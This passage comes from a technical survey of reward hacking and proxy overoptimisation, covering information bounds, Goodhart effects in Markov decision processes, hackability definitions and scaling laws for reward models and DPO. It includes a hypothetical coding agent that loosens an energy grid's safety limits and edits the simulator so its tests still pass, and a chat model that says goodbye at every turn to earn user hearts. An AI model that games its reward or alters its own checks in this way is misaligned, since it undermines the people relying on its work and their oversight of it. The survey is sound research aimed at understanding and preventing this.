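Optimising these proxies usually doesn't lead to the very worst feasible state. In the example with exponentials, that state has both attributes at −5 and is worth −297, and optimising any proxy that rewards both attributes would lead away from it. For a proxy of this kind to be fully catastrophic, there must be a state that is better than every alternative in some attribute and worse in another. Cross and colleagues say that such a state is possible but not very natural.

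### How much information a safe proxy needs

These results show that disastrous proxies exist. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy argue in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that a very capable agent will typically cause a catastrophe unless its proxy contains an enormous amount of information about the true reward. They consider proxies that score outcomes regardless of how the agent achieved them.

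Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe by comparison with two baselines. The first is the best expected result of a policy chosen with no knowledge of the environment or the true reward. For example, a robot with a randomly initialised controller falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. The second is the expected result when a capable agent optimises a reward function containing no information about the true reward. Such an agent might rearrange the world into something nobody wants. They assume that the second result is far worse than the first, and they count any value below a threshold between the two as catastrophic.

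In one of their examples, a coding agent manages software for an energy grid. Its proxy counts power cuts and checks whether the code passes simulation tests. Since most power cuts are protective shutdowns, the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them and modifies the simulator so the tests still pass. A designer who noticed this could patch the proxy, but Marklund and colleagues argue there are too many possible failures to list in advance.

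The *attainability* of an outcome is the highest probability with which an agent that knows its environment could bring it about, averaged over the environments it might face. Let A be the largest attainability of any outcome, v the safety threshold and b the baseline. Here b is the average result of optimising an uninformed reward plus half the standard deviation of that result. To keep the expected true value at v or above, the proxy must contain at least

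(1/A) × [v log₂(v/b) + (1 − v) log₂((1 − v)/(1 − b))]

bits of information about the true reward. The bracket is the KL divergence between two coins that land heads with probabilities v and b, measured in bits.

With v = 0.5 and b = 0.01, the bracket is

0.5 × log₂ 50 + 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.99) ≈ 2.82 − 0.49 = 2.33 bits.

If A is one in a million, the proxy needs at least 2.33 million bits.

A simplified version shows why the two factors multiply. Suppose each outcome is either good or bad, and the outcomes are sorted at random into a million groups. The environment lets the agent reach only one group. The agent learns which one, but the designer must choose the proxy beforehand. Since the agent will choose the highest-scoring outcome in the reachable group, the proxy must rank a good outcome highest in about half the groups. An outcome picked from a group without any information about its true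 rewards is good 1% of the time, and raising this to 50% takes at least 2.33 bits of information about those rewards. Because rewards in different groups are independent, learning about one group reveals nothing about the others, so the bits needed for each group add up.

The requirement in this example is about 290 kilobytes, which is not prohibitive. Each comparison between a pair of outcomes conveys at most one bit, so meeting it would take at least 2.3 million comparisons. Marklund and colleagues suggest that specifying a single outcome for the coding agent might take terabytes, and that a plan for all contingencies might need millions or billions of outcomes. But the formula includes only the bits needed to pick out some safe outcome, far fewer than a full description needs. If one outcome in a billion is safe, about 30 bits are enough to identify a safe one on a shared list, however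 large the file describing it. The total reaches terabytes per outcome only if safe outcomes are almost unimaginably rare.

The independence assumption matters more. If true rewards are independent across outcomes, knowing that one blackout is bad gives no information about whether another would be. Marklund and colleagues call this a limitation and prove a second version, in which outcomes fall into known categories. All outcomes in a category have the same true reward, and different categories are independent. The formula stays the same, but A is now the attainability of a whole category. They argue that A may still be tiny, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable or unattainable together.

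That argument works for narrow categories. A broad one, such as "the grid keeps running and its safety limits stay in place", may be achievable in almost every environment. A is then close to 1, and the requirement falls from 2.33 million bits to about 2.33 bits. So the size of the bound depends mostly on whether a few broad categories cover what people care about, which the theorem does not establish.

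The result also requires that the true reward be independent of what is attainable, and it assumes that the designer fixes the proxy before the agent learns about its environment. Marklund and colleagues suggest that continuing to learn people's preferences might avoid the problem. They also note that developers usually stop training early and deploy a fixed system, which may not be optimising any such objective. They acknowledge that most known examples of reward hacking have been benign.

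### Why limited optimisation can still help

Marklund and colleagues state a Goldilocks' law, under which limited optimisation can help even if the proxy contains very little information. They start with a random choice among the policies that look best to someone who knows nothing about the environment, then apply an exponential tilt towards the proxy. If some of these policies can turn out better than others, then for any positive number of bits, some proxy with at most that much information improves on the starting value when optimised at a suitable strength.

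The proof uses a proxy equal to c × r* plus independent normal noise, where c can be arbitrarily small. By the covariance formula for the exponential tilt, the true value initially rises at a rate of c times the average variance in true value among the starting policies. This rate is positive because the noise is unrelated to the true reward.

However, the guarantee is weak. A proxy with very little information has a very small c, so the improvement may be tiny. The theorem also does not establish how much optimisation is safe. It guarantees only that some suitable proxy exists, so a real reward model with systematic errors may fail from the first step.

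### From possible to probable

Cross and colleagues note that they have shown only that catastrophic proxies exist, not that training is likely to produce them. They call the proxy with thin spikes unnatural and expect most natural proxies that pass a strict test to be well aligned. They still recommend research into designs that limit optimisation, such as quantilisers, which sample from a top fraction of outputs instead of choosing the highest-scoring one.

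To estimate a probability, one has to assume something about how errors arise. Suppose the reference policy produces one ordinary outcome 99.9% of the time. This outcome is worth 1, and the proxy scores it correctly. The remaining 0.1% is divided equally among N outcomes worth 0, whose scores have independent normal errors with mean 0. An unlimited optimiser chooses a worthless outcome if even one of them scores above 1. The table gives the probability of this for two standard deviations:

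| Number of worthless outcomes, N | Standard deviation 0.2 | Standard deviation 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.003% | 4.2% |
| 1,000 | 0.03% | 35% |
| 1 million | 25% | Almost 100% |
| 1 billion | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |

The expected average error is constant within each column, at about 0.00016 in one and 0.00024 in the other. Enough bad outcomes with independent errors make disaster nearly certain, even without a carefully placed spike. But if the errors have a standard deviation of 0.1, the probability of disaster is negligible even with a billion outcomes, because a bad outcome would need an error of ten standard deviations to score above 1.

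This is consistent with the earlier result that independent error cannot cause harm. That result involved many good outputs, so some of them had large positive errors too. Here only one outcome is good, and it is selected only if its score exceeds those of a vast number of bad outcomes.

A learned proxy generalises, so similar outcomes tend to get similar scores and their errors are not independent. If a million worthless outcomes fall into 100 equal groups, and the outcomes in each group share the same error, the probability of at least one disastrous error drops from almost 100% to 4.2%, the same as for 100 independent outcomes. But if there is such an error, it covers 10,000 outcomes instead of one, so even a weak optimiser will find it more easily.

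Cross and colleagues suggest modelling the errors with a *simplicity prior*, which gives a function more probability the shorter the program that computes it. They cite evidence that machine learning tends to favour simple functions. But a program's length depends on the programming language. A particular catastrophic proxy is likely under a language that has a one-symbol command for it, and almost impossible under one that needs thousands of extra symbols to express it. Cross notes that the choice of language can make the probability of catastrophe arbitrarily large or small. A useful estimate would need a language that matches the biases of a real training process.

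A preference for simple functions doesn't always favour safe proxies either. It disfavours a proxy that adds a spike to the true reward, because the spike takes extra description. But a proxy that leaves out an attribute, or gives it a constant weight when its importance changes, can be simpler than the true reward. Those errors lowered the true value from −2 to −148 in the example with exponentials.

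## What changes when rewards are earned over many steps?

A robot or software agent takes many actions, and each one affects the situations it meets later. The standard model for this is the *Markov decision process*. At each step the agent is in some state s, takes an action a and receives a reward R(s, a). The environment then moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on s and a. A reward t steps away counts γᵗ times as much as an immediate one, where the discount factor γ is at most 1. A policy now gives the probability of each action in each state. Its value V(π), called its *return* in reinforcement learning, is the expected discounted sum of rewards.

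### Counting visits

The *occupancy measure* of a policy records how often it takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted:

η_π(s, a) = Σₜ γᵗ × P(sₜ = s and aₜ = a).

If every episode has the same length and γ = 1, this is the expected number of visits. The expected reward at step t is the sum of P(sₜ = s and aₜ = a) × R(s, a) over all states and actions. Adding up the steps gives

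V(π) = Σ η_π(s, a) × R(s, a),

so the return is linear in the occupancy measure. Replacing R with the error e gives the overestimate, and dividing and multiplying by the reference policy's visits gives

V̂(π_opt) − V(π_opt) = Σ η_ref(s, a) × w(s, a) × e(s, a), where w = η_opt/η_ref.

This is the earlier identity with visits in place of outputs, so the earlier limits on the overestimate still apply. But errors now add up over an episode, so a proxy that is 0.01 too high at every step overestimates the total reward of a 100-step episode by 1. The density ratio can also become far larger than in the earlier examples.

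### A lock with 20 choices

Suppose an agent makes 20 choices between left and right. Each right turn earns 0.05, so the best possible return is 1. The reference policy chooses at random and averages a return of 0.5. The proxy is correct everywhere except in the final state reached by turning left 20 times, where it gives a reward of 2 instead of 0.

The reference policy reaches this state once in 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 episodes, so the proxy's average error per episode is about 0.000002, and its correlation with the true return is above 0.999. But a planner that maximises the proxy turns left every time. Its proxy return is 2 and its true return is 0, which is worse than choosing at random. The density ratio of the flawed state is 1,048,576, and the KL divergence is log 1,048,576, or 13.9 nats. The overestimate is the density ratio times the average error, or 1,048,576 × 2/1,048,576 = 2.

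As with the twenty railway switches, best-of-n would need about 730,000 random episodes for an even chance of finding the flaw. A planner can avoid that search by working backwards. At the last choice, if every turn so far has been left, another left turn scores 2 and a right turn scores 0.05. One choice earlier, left leads to a state worth 2, while right leads to at most 0.1. Left is better at every earlier choice for the same reason. The planner has to distinguish situations only by the step number and whether every turn so far has been left, so it evaluates just 39 of them.

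Reinforcement learning researchers have long used such "combination locks" to test exploration. *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?* (2018) traces the construction back at least to Koenig and Simmons. In the usual version, the final state holds a reward the agent should find. *Jump-Start Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that a learner that starts with random binary choices needs at least 2ᴴ episodes on average to see a reward that is H steps away. *Kinematic State Abstraction and Provably Efficient Rich-Observation Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses a lock with ten actions and 100 steps, where random play succeeds with probability 10⁻¹⁰⁰.

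When the proxy's flaw is in the final state instead, an agent that explores at random will probably never find it, and this difficulty protects the designer. Giving the agent a better way to explore or an accurate model of the environment removes that protection, even though the proxy and its average error stay the same.

### Why the ratio grows, and when it does not

The probability of a path is the product of its action probabilities and the environment's transition probabilities. The transition probabilities are the same under both policies, so they cancel in the density ratio. The ratio is therefore a product with one factor per step, which is the action's probability under the optimised policy divided by its probability under the reference policy. In the lock, each factor is 2, and 20 of them multiply to about a million. The KL divergence grows only in proportion to the number of steps,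 because the logarithm turns this product into a sum.

The growth is much slower if the reference policy already tends to take the required actions. The table gives the density ratio of a single path that the optimised policy always follows:

| Reference policy's probability of each required action | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1,048,576 | 1.3 × 10³⁰ |
| 0.9 | 8.2 | 38,000 |
| 0.99 | 1.2 | 2.7 |

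Longer episodes do no harm by themselves if different paths lead back to the same states. Suppose an agent presses one of two buttons 20 times, and the state never changes. Random play would press the first button all 20 times in only about one in a million episodes. But it presses that button half the time, so a policy that always presses it does so only twice as often, however long the episode. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) uses a one-state problem like this to show that comparing the probabilities of whole paths can make an easy problem look exponentially hard. If three particular presses in a row trigger a flaw in the proxy, a policy can trigger it at most 8 times as often as random play does.

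*Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (2018) uses this difference to estimate a policy's value from another policy's data. Its method weights single visits to states and actions, which avoids the long product, but it works only if the state contains everything relevant about the past. Otherwise, the lowest achievable variance of such estimates generally grows exponentially with length, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026). A language model that writes one token at a time is closer to the lock than to the buttons, because its state is the whole text so far and different texts never merge.

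### Where the proxy and the true return part

In the lock example, the loss comes from one state where the proxy is badly wrong. Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024) show in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* that a milder disagreement between two rewards can also make the true return rise and then fall as the proxy is optimised. They treat each occupancy measure as a point, with one coordinate for every pair of state and action. The points for all policies form a *polytope*, a shape with flat faces, and each corner corresponds to a policy that never randomises. Both returns are linear on this shape, so each has one direction in which it rises fastest. The angle between these directions measures how far apart the rewards are, and it is zero exactly when they rank all policies the same way.

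For example, a robot with a single state can mop, dust or wait. The true rewards are 3, 2 and 0, and the proxy rewards are 2, 3 and 0. The robot starts by doing each a third of the time, then changes its behaviour in whatever direction raises the proxy fastest.

| Stage | Mop | Dust | Wait | Proxy reward per step | True reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 33% | 33% | 33% | 1.67 | 1.67 |
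| Reaches a face | 40% | 60% | 0% | 2.6 | 2.4 |
| Reaches a corner | 0% | 100% | 0% | 3 | 2 |

At first the robot mostly spends less time waiting, which raises both rewards. Once it no longer waits at all, it has reached a face of the polytope and can't continue in the same direction. The only way left to raise the proxy is to replace mopping with dusting, which lowers the true reward.

When the path hits a face, the true return can fall only if the angle between the two rewards is larger than the angle between the proxy and the perpendicular to the face. In the example, these angles are 38° and 19°. A long path may hit many faces. The proxy's gain per unit of distance never increases along the path, so the path turns further from its original direction and a fall becomes more likely. Real training algorithms don't follow this path exactly, but Karwowski and colleagues expect most of them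 to approximate it.

They looked for drops in the true return in small simulated environments: grids of up to 14 × 14 squares, grids with a cliff the agent could slip off, branching trees, and environments with up to 512 states and random transitions. In each environment, they drew two random reward functions and blended them to make proxies at varying distances from the true reward, then optimised each proxy with increasing strength. The true return rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 cases.

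That figure counts any fall, however small. In follow-up experiments, the average fall was typically a few per cent or less of the range between the worst and best policies. The figure also depends on how the random rewards were chosen, and these may not resemble the mistakes of designers or reward models. The effect of the angle between the proxy and the true reward is better supported than the exact percentage. At larger angles, the true return peaked earlier and fell further. The number of states made no significant difference.

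Falls were also slightly larger for agents that gave more weight to the future, though the correlation with γ was only 0.07. When the flaw is far away, γ can determine whether the agent pursues it. In the lock, a planner with γ = 0.9 always turns right, because 20 small rewards outweigh a distant reward of 2, but a planner with γ = 0.95 always turns left. An agent that considers only the next reward also turns right. *MONA* (2025) bases a training method on such short-sighted optimisation.

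### Stopping before the true return can fall

Karwowski and colleagues derive a stopping rule for a designer who knows that the angle between the proxy and the true reward is at most θ. Suppose the next change in the policy makes an angle φ with the proxy. The true reward could then be as much as φ + θ away from the direction of change. If that sum is more than 90°, the true return might fall. The rule is therefore to stop as soon as

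cos φ < sin θ.

In the robot example, replacing mopping with dusting has cos φ = 0.33, which is less than sin 38° = 0.62, so the rule stops the robot when it reaches the face, where the true reward peaks at 2.4. But the rule must account for every true reward within 38° of the proxy, including the proxy itself. If the proxy had been exactly right, stopping there would have given up 0.4 of a possible 3.

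The rule prevented every fall in true reward in the experiments, but on average it gave substantially less true reward than full optimisation. The average loss was about 10% in the random environments, 20% in the trees, 30% in the ordinary grids and 44% in the grids with a cliff. Stopping early did better than full optimisation in some runs, and in at least half the runs in random environments it lost almost nothing. Karwowski and colleagues therefore see the rule as most useful where avoiding a fall is essential.

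It also requires an upper limit on θ, and the guarantee fails if that limit is lower than the true angle. The angle differs from the average error under the reference policy because it depends on rewards in states that the reference policy almost never visits. One would therefore have to estimate it separately, for instance by asking experts to judge the true reward.

### When is a pair of rewards hackable?

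The stopping rule relies on the optimiser following a particular kind of path. Skalse and colleagues make no assumption about the path, because training often ends at unexpected policies. They call two reward functions *hackable* relative to a set of policies if the functions rank at least one pair of policies in the set in opposite orders.

Over all stochastic policies, the only unhackable pairs besides those with a constant reward are pairs that rank all policies identically, a case that the paper's abstract omits. Linearity explains why. Let u be the direction in which the proxy return rises fastest and u* the corresponding direction for the true return, both with length 1 and with an angle θ between them. Now change the policy slightly in the direction u − u*. For small steps, the proxy return changes in proportion to

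u · (u − u*) = 1 − cos θ,

and the true return in proportion to

u* · (u − u*) = cos θ − 1.

The first is positive and the second is negative for any angle above zero, so even the slightest difference between the rewards makes the pair hackable.

The argument requires only that the policy can be changed a little in every direction. The theorem therefore still holds if we consider only the policies within a fixed margin of the best one, however small, or only nearly deterministic policies.

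Finite sets of policies are different. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that decides which of three rooms to clean. The true reward is 1 for each room cleaned, while the proxy counts only the attic and the bedroom. If the robot must either clean a room or leave it, this pair of rewards is unhackable. If it can also randomise, the pair becomes hackable. Cleaning only the attic, with probability 0.5, has a proxy value and a true value of 0.5. This is higher on the proxy but lower on the true reward than always cleaning only the kitchen, which has a proxy value of 0 and a true value of 1.

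They prove that a useful unhackable proxy exists for nearly any finite set of policies. The proof gradually turns the true reward into its opposite and stops when two policies with different values first become equal. The reward at that point reverses none of the original rankings. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a gap in the theorem, which fails if all the policies' occupancy measures lie on one line, because any reward that isn't constant on that line either keeps the original order or reverses it.

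*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) applies the definition to the smallest interesting set, which contains just the optimised policy and the reference policy. If optimisation has raised the proxy return, this pair is hackable exactly when optimisation has caused harm.

### What hackability leaves out

Optimising an unhackable proxy can still fall short of the best possible true value. The robot that chooses whether to clean each room can get the highest proxy reward without cleaning the kitchen, for a true value of 2 instead of 3. A constant proxy is also unhackable, but optimising it achieves nothing.

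Hackability also does not imply a large loss. If the two rewards differ by an angle of 1°, moving in the direction u − u* lowers the true return at less than 1% of the fastest possible rate, and an optimiser that follows the proxy directly will at first raise the true return almost as fast as possible. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition may be too strict and that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking. They suggest ignoring small differences or weighting disagreements by how likely an optimiser is to encounter them. The definition also treats both directions of disagreement alike, although a policy with a low proxy reward and a high true reward is usually less worrying than the reverse.

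The angle between the proxy and true rewards gives some of the missing information. It belongs to a family of distances for which *STARC* (2023) proves upper and lower bounds on the worst-case gap on the true objective, so that gap is small if and only if the distance is small.

One can also ask how large a reversal has to be before it counts. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* does this for an agent that plans with an inaccurate model of its environment. A reversal counts only if the real environment prefers one policy by more than some tolerance and the model prefers the other by more than the same tolerance. Applied to rewards, this definition gives a simple guarantee. If the proxy is wrong by at most δ at every step, it misjudges each policy by at most δ/(1 − γ). A reversal larger than a tolerance t requires misjudging two policies by more than 2t in total, so none can occur if

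1/(1 − γ) ≤ t/δ.

The left side is the *effective horizon*, roughly the number of steps that matter to the agent. With δ = 0.01 and t = 1, the guarantee covers 100 steps.

Errors in the model of the environment are more damaging, because one wrong transition can affect every later reward. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the model's transition probabilities are off by at most 0.01 for any set of next states, the paper's formula guarantees the same tolerance for only 11 steps. For small errors, the safe horizon grows roughly as √(t/δ) instead of t/δ.

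Like the 2δ guarantee, these guarantees depend on the largest error in any state. In the lock, that error is 2, so the guarantee for rewards with a tolerance of 1 doesn't cover even a single step.

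## What happens when learned reward models are optimised?

Guarantees that depend on the largest error in any state are of little use for a learned reward model, because nobody can check its score on every possible text. Researchers can instead optimise real reward models and measure the effect on the true objective, but this is expensive if people have to judge the outputs at every stage. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) avoided this expense by using a second reward model in place of human judges, and most later experiments copy its design.

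### A reward model in place of people

In this design, a fixed *gold reward model* defines the true reward. Gao and colleagues used one with 6 billion parameters, from the project that produced OpenAI's InstructGPT. A language model generated pairs of answers to ordinary instructions, and the researchers always labelled the answer with the higher gold score as better. Each proxy was trained on 90,000 of these comparisons. The proxies were all smaller than the gold model, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters.

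The researchers then optimised a language model with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, using either best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning. They set the gold score of the starting policy to zero. With both methods, the gold score rose at first, then fell while the proxy score kept rising, a pattern they called *overoptimisation*.

The shape of the gold curve depended on the method. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, they found that

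best-of-n: gold score = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (a − b × log d)

fitted well, with constants a and b that depend on the proxy. (They write α and β. This β is not the strength of an exponential tilt.)

For best-of-n, the formula peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at d = a/b, where d is twice as large and the KL divergence is four times as large. If the peak comes at 2 nats, or about 20 draws, optimisation starts to do net harm at 8 nats, or about 8,100 draws. For reinforcement learning, the formula returns to zero at e times the peak's d, which is about 7.4 times its KL divergence. The reinforcement learning formula can't be right very close to the start, because its slope there is infinite.

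Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data for up to 1,000 draws, about 6 nats. The formula then predicted well the results of a new experiment with up to 60,000 draws, about 10 nats. They never found a satisfactory formula for the proxy score.

Reinforcement learning took far more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach its peak gold score, and also to decline from it. Some changes to a policy increase the divergence without affecting either reward, and a small, well-targeted change can have a large effect. Gao and colleagues therefore warn against using KL divergence to compare methods. When they plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike, though reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

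### Larger reward models and more data

Larger proxies gave higher gold scores, and the fitted constants changed smoothly with proxy size. For reinforcement learning, one value of the constant *a* worked for proxies of every size, while *b* shrank as the proxies grew. Larger proxies therefore did better because the decline in gold score was weaker.

More data also helped, but less regularly. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance, and optimising them barely raised the gold score. Repeating the same data four times made no difference to the gold score, whereas four times as much new data raised it substantially. There was weak evidence that proxies with equal loss on held-out comparisons performed about equally well under optimisation, whatever their sizes. Average accuracy was therefore informative about performance under optimisation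 here, where all the proxies came from one family and learned from the same kind of data.

The size of the optimised language model had little effect on overoptimisation. A model with 6 billion parameters performed better before optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, and gained less from it. But its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was almost the same. Gao and colleagues compared only these two sizes, both very small by current standards, and they caution that their curves may not hold for systems that can deliberately manipulate the proxy.

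### What the curves imply about the errors

If the error were normal and independent of the true reward, the gold score would keep rising in proportion to d, as the first term, a × d, does. Gao and colleagues attribute the gap between that term's slope and the proxy score's slope to regressional error, which makes high-scoring answers worse than their scores suggest but still better than average. They attribute most of the decline to extremal error, which occurs when optimisation reaches answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, longer answers might be better throughout the training data, so the proxy keeps rewarding length after it stops helping.

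Sparse errors like the worthless responses in the worked example could still produce the gradual decline, because the published curves are averages over many prompts. On a single prompt, a flaw with probability p has almost no effect until n approaches 1/p. The chance of choosing a flawed response then climbs from 10% to 90% as n grows 22-fold, which adds about 3 nats of KL divergence. Suppose each prompt has its own flaw, and the flaws' probabilities are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from one in ten to one in a million. Each additional nat then causes about another 9% of the prompts to fail, so the average loss grows roughly in proportion to the KL divergence, which is also the form of the term −b × d².

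A smooth average curve could therefore result from a sudden collapse on each prompt or from an error that grows slowly on all of them. Distinguishing the two would require curves for individual prompts.

### Overoptimisation without a separate reward model

Some training methods skip the reward model and fit the language model directly to people's choices between pairs of answers. The best known is direct preference optimisation, or DPO. It rests on the formula for the exponential tilt, which can be solved for the reward:

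r̂(y) = (1/β) × log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + a constant.

Any language model thus defines an implicit reward. DPO adjusts the model until this implicit reward agrees with the recorded choices.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, which use different loss functions. They trained Pythia language models of three sizes, from 1 billion to 6.9 billion parameters, to summarise Reddit posts at seven optimisation strengths. To approximate the true objective, they had GPT-4 compare each summary with one from the dataset.

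The win rate again rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. Runs with a loose KL constraint performed best after only a quarter of the training data and then got worse. The formula for reinforcement learning also fitted the win rates, though a formula quadratic in d, like the one for best-of-n, fitted them about equally well. The smallest model began to decline almost immediately, while the largest model trained with IPO showed little or no decline.

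Rafailov and colleagues attribute the problem to preference data that doesn't fully determine the policy. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers that the reference policy produces equally often. The data contains only two comparisons, in which one person preferred the first answer to the second and another preferred the second to the first. DPO's loss is then lowest whenever the first two answers are equally likely. A policy can minimise the loss by giving them 50% each, or by giving them 0.5% each and the third answer 99%, even though nobody has judged the third answer.

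In a small artificial environment with a single recorded preference, all three methods moved substantial probability to sequences missing from the data, which is another form of the coverage problem.

### How much optimisation can the data support?

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the curves depend on the amount of data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* proposes one. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the largest KL divergence allowed, the best achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

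√min(log M, K).

The theory starts from a simple model. There is a large universe of responses, and their true rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each response is a suitable answer to a given prompt with probability p. The comparisons cover M pairs of responses, picked without knowledge of the rewards or of the prompt to come. The starting policy also knows nothing about the rewards. The gain of any policy is then at most

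σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM))).

The proof limits the gain in two separate ways.

The limit that K places on the gain in true reward follows from the same inequality as the KL bound on the overestimate, with the true reward in place of the error. For any t > 0, the gain is at most K/t + tσ²/2. This bound is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

The limit from M is a counting argument. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the data reveals nothing about any others, so choosing one of those gains nothing on average. About 2pM of the compared responses suit the prompt. Even a policy that knew their exact rewards could do no better than pick the best of them, and the best of N normal draws lies on average at most σ√(2 log N) above the mean. (The extra 1 in the formula covers the option of choosing none of them.)

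The bound is nearly achievable. M comparisons are enough to compare every pair in a set of about √(2M) responses, and so to rank the whole set. Picking the best suitable response from the set gains about σ√(2 log(p√(2M))) when K is large enough. Because log √M is half of log M, the upper limit is only about √2 times this gain when there is plenty of data. The growth rate is the same with noisy labels, though noise lowers the guaranteed gain when data is limited.

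The experiment used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. A separate language model, the reference policy, wrote 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, which gave 300 non-overlapping pairs per prompt and 300,000 comparisons. The researchers trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons, enlarging the training set by adding prompts with all their comparisons. They then applied best-of-n to 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each, and recorded the highest gold score each proxy reached at any n. They also tried an exponential tilt over the same responses.

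The table shows how well four growth rates fit these peaks. The figures are R², the share of the variation that a fitted curve accounts for:

| Peak gain grows in line with | 0.6B proxy, best-of-n | 0.6B proxy, best-of-n, noisy labels | 4B proxy, exponential tilt |
|---|---|---|---|
| √log M | 0.992 | 0.951 | 0.970 |
| log M | 0.990 | 0.954 | 0.963 |
| √M | 0.803 | 0.775 | 0.721 |
| M | 0.571 | 0.537 | 0.476 |

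The results clearly favour logarithmic growth over growth in proportion to M or √M. The evidence for √log M over log M is weaker, because the two curves are hard to tell apart. Between M = 600 and M = 300,000 comparisons, √log M differs from a straight line in log M by only about 4% of its total rise. With noiseless labels, statistical tests favoured √log M for the two larger proxies but not for the smallest.

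Collecting more comparisons therefore has steeply diminishing returns. If the gain is proportional to √log M, where M is the number of comparisons, squaring M, for example from 1,000 to a million, raises the gain by only 41%.

The formula can also guide the choice of K. When K is below log(pM), the data could support more optimisation. Above that level, more divergence cannot raise the limit on the true gain and may only exploit the proxy's errors. The researchers therefore recommend increasing K in step with log(pM), so ten times as many comparisons justify about 2.3 more nats of divergence. Since best-of-n has a KL divergence of about log n − 1, n can grow in proportion to the number of comparisons.

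This rule gives how fast K should grow, but not its value. The probability p describes how far comparisons on one prompt help with another, and nobody has measured it. 300,000 comparisons would support about 8 nats if p were 0.01, but 3.4 if p were 0.0001. The experiment tested how high the peaks were, but not whether they occurred at the recommended divergence. Finding each peak also required the gold score, which a developer doesn't have.

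The theory also doesn't explain why the true reward falls. Its guarantee assumes an ideal proxy, which scores each response by its expected true reward given the comparisons. Such a proxy is right on average about whatever the optimiser chooses, so optimising it harder can never lower the expected true reward. The gain levels off when the information in the comparisons runs out. The true reward can fall only if the proxy's high scores are higher than its own training data supports, as happens when a reward model extrapolates a pattern too far.

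### Errors among the highest scorers

Zhang and colleagues' theory, some of which appeared earlier, puts the damage in the proxy's highest scores. Assume that the proxy scores each response by some function of its true reward, and that both rewards are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 under the reference policy. Let g(u) be the true reward of responses that score u. The exponential tilt then has a true value of

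V = ∫₀¹ g(u) × β exp(βu)/(exp(β) − 1) du.

This is the best-of-n formula with an exponential weight in place of n × uⁿ⁻¹. At β = 10, which is only 1.3 nats from the reference policy, the top tenth of scores gets 63% of the weight and the bottom half gets 0.7%.

The large losses occur when a proxy ranks poor responses at the top. Confusing excellent responses with great ones reduces the true reward only slightly, as the earlier calculation for a reversed top tenth showed. This conflicts with Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that a proxy must above all distinguish excellent responses from great ones.

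They tested the idea with *rubrics*, which are lists of yes-or-no criteria written for each prompt. One language model writes the criteria, another checks which of them a response meets, and the reward is the weighted share that it meets. They improved the rubrics by showing the rubric writer two strong responses and asking for criteria that would separate them. They then trained Qwen3-8B-Base, an 8-billion-parameter language model, using each version of the rubrics as the reward. GPT-4.1 wrote the rubrics and served as the gold judge.

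The table gives each rubric's agreement with the gold judge on pairs of responses from a stronger and a weaker model, and then the results of training on health questions. "Great" responses came from Gemini 2.5 Pro and "good" ones from the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The win rate is against Qwen3-8B, and HealthBench is an independent medical benchmark.

| Rubric | Agreement, stronger responses | Agreement, weaker responses | Win rate after training | HealthBench score |
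|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written from the prompt only | 40.3% | 66.2% | 21.7% | 0.300 |
| Refined with one good pair | 42.2% | 67.9% | 22.4% | 0.291 |
| Refined with one great pair | 45.8% | 66.7% | 26.5% | 0.316 |
| Refined with four great pairs | 49.2% | 68.9% | 31.4% | 0.335 |
| Refined with four great and diverse pairs | 47.9% | 69.8% | 34.4% | 0.351 |

(Ties count as disagreement, which is why some figures are below 50%.)

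Most of the improvements are weak evidence about the effect of agreement on strong responses, because agreement rose on weaker responses too. The most informative comparison is between the second and third rows. The rubric refined on great responses agreed with the judge more often on strong responses and slightly less often on weak ones than the rubric refined on good responses, and it trained a better model. The differences in agreement are small, though, and the last two rows fit this pattern less well, since the diverse rubric agreed less often on strong responses than the one above it but produced the best model.

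In longer training, both the win rate and the benchmark score peaked early and then fell quickly with the original rubrics or with rubrics refined on a single pair. The most refined rubrics delayed this overoptimisation considerably but did not prevent it.

### Two features that took over

Two studies each identify a specific feature that the proxy overrates and measure how much more common it became as the model was optimised. A curve of average scores doesn't show what the model is doing wrong in this way.

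In the simpler case, users of a chat model could react to its messages with a heart. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a reward model that predicts these reactions and two language models trained partly to earn them. Messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive a heart in the training data, because people tend to leave one when a conversation ends. The share of messages containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2% after moderate optimisation and to 2.8% after stronger optimisation. Both trained models asked about half as many follow-up questions as before, and the more heavily optimised one sometimes said goodbye at every turn.

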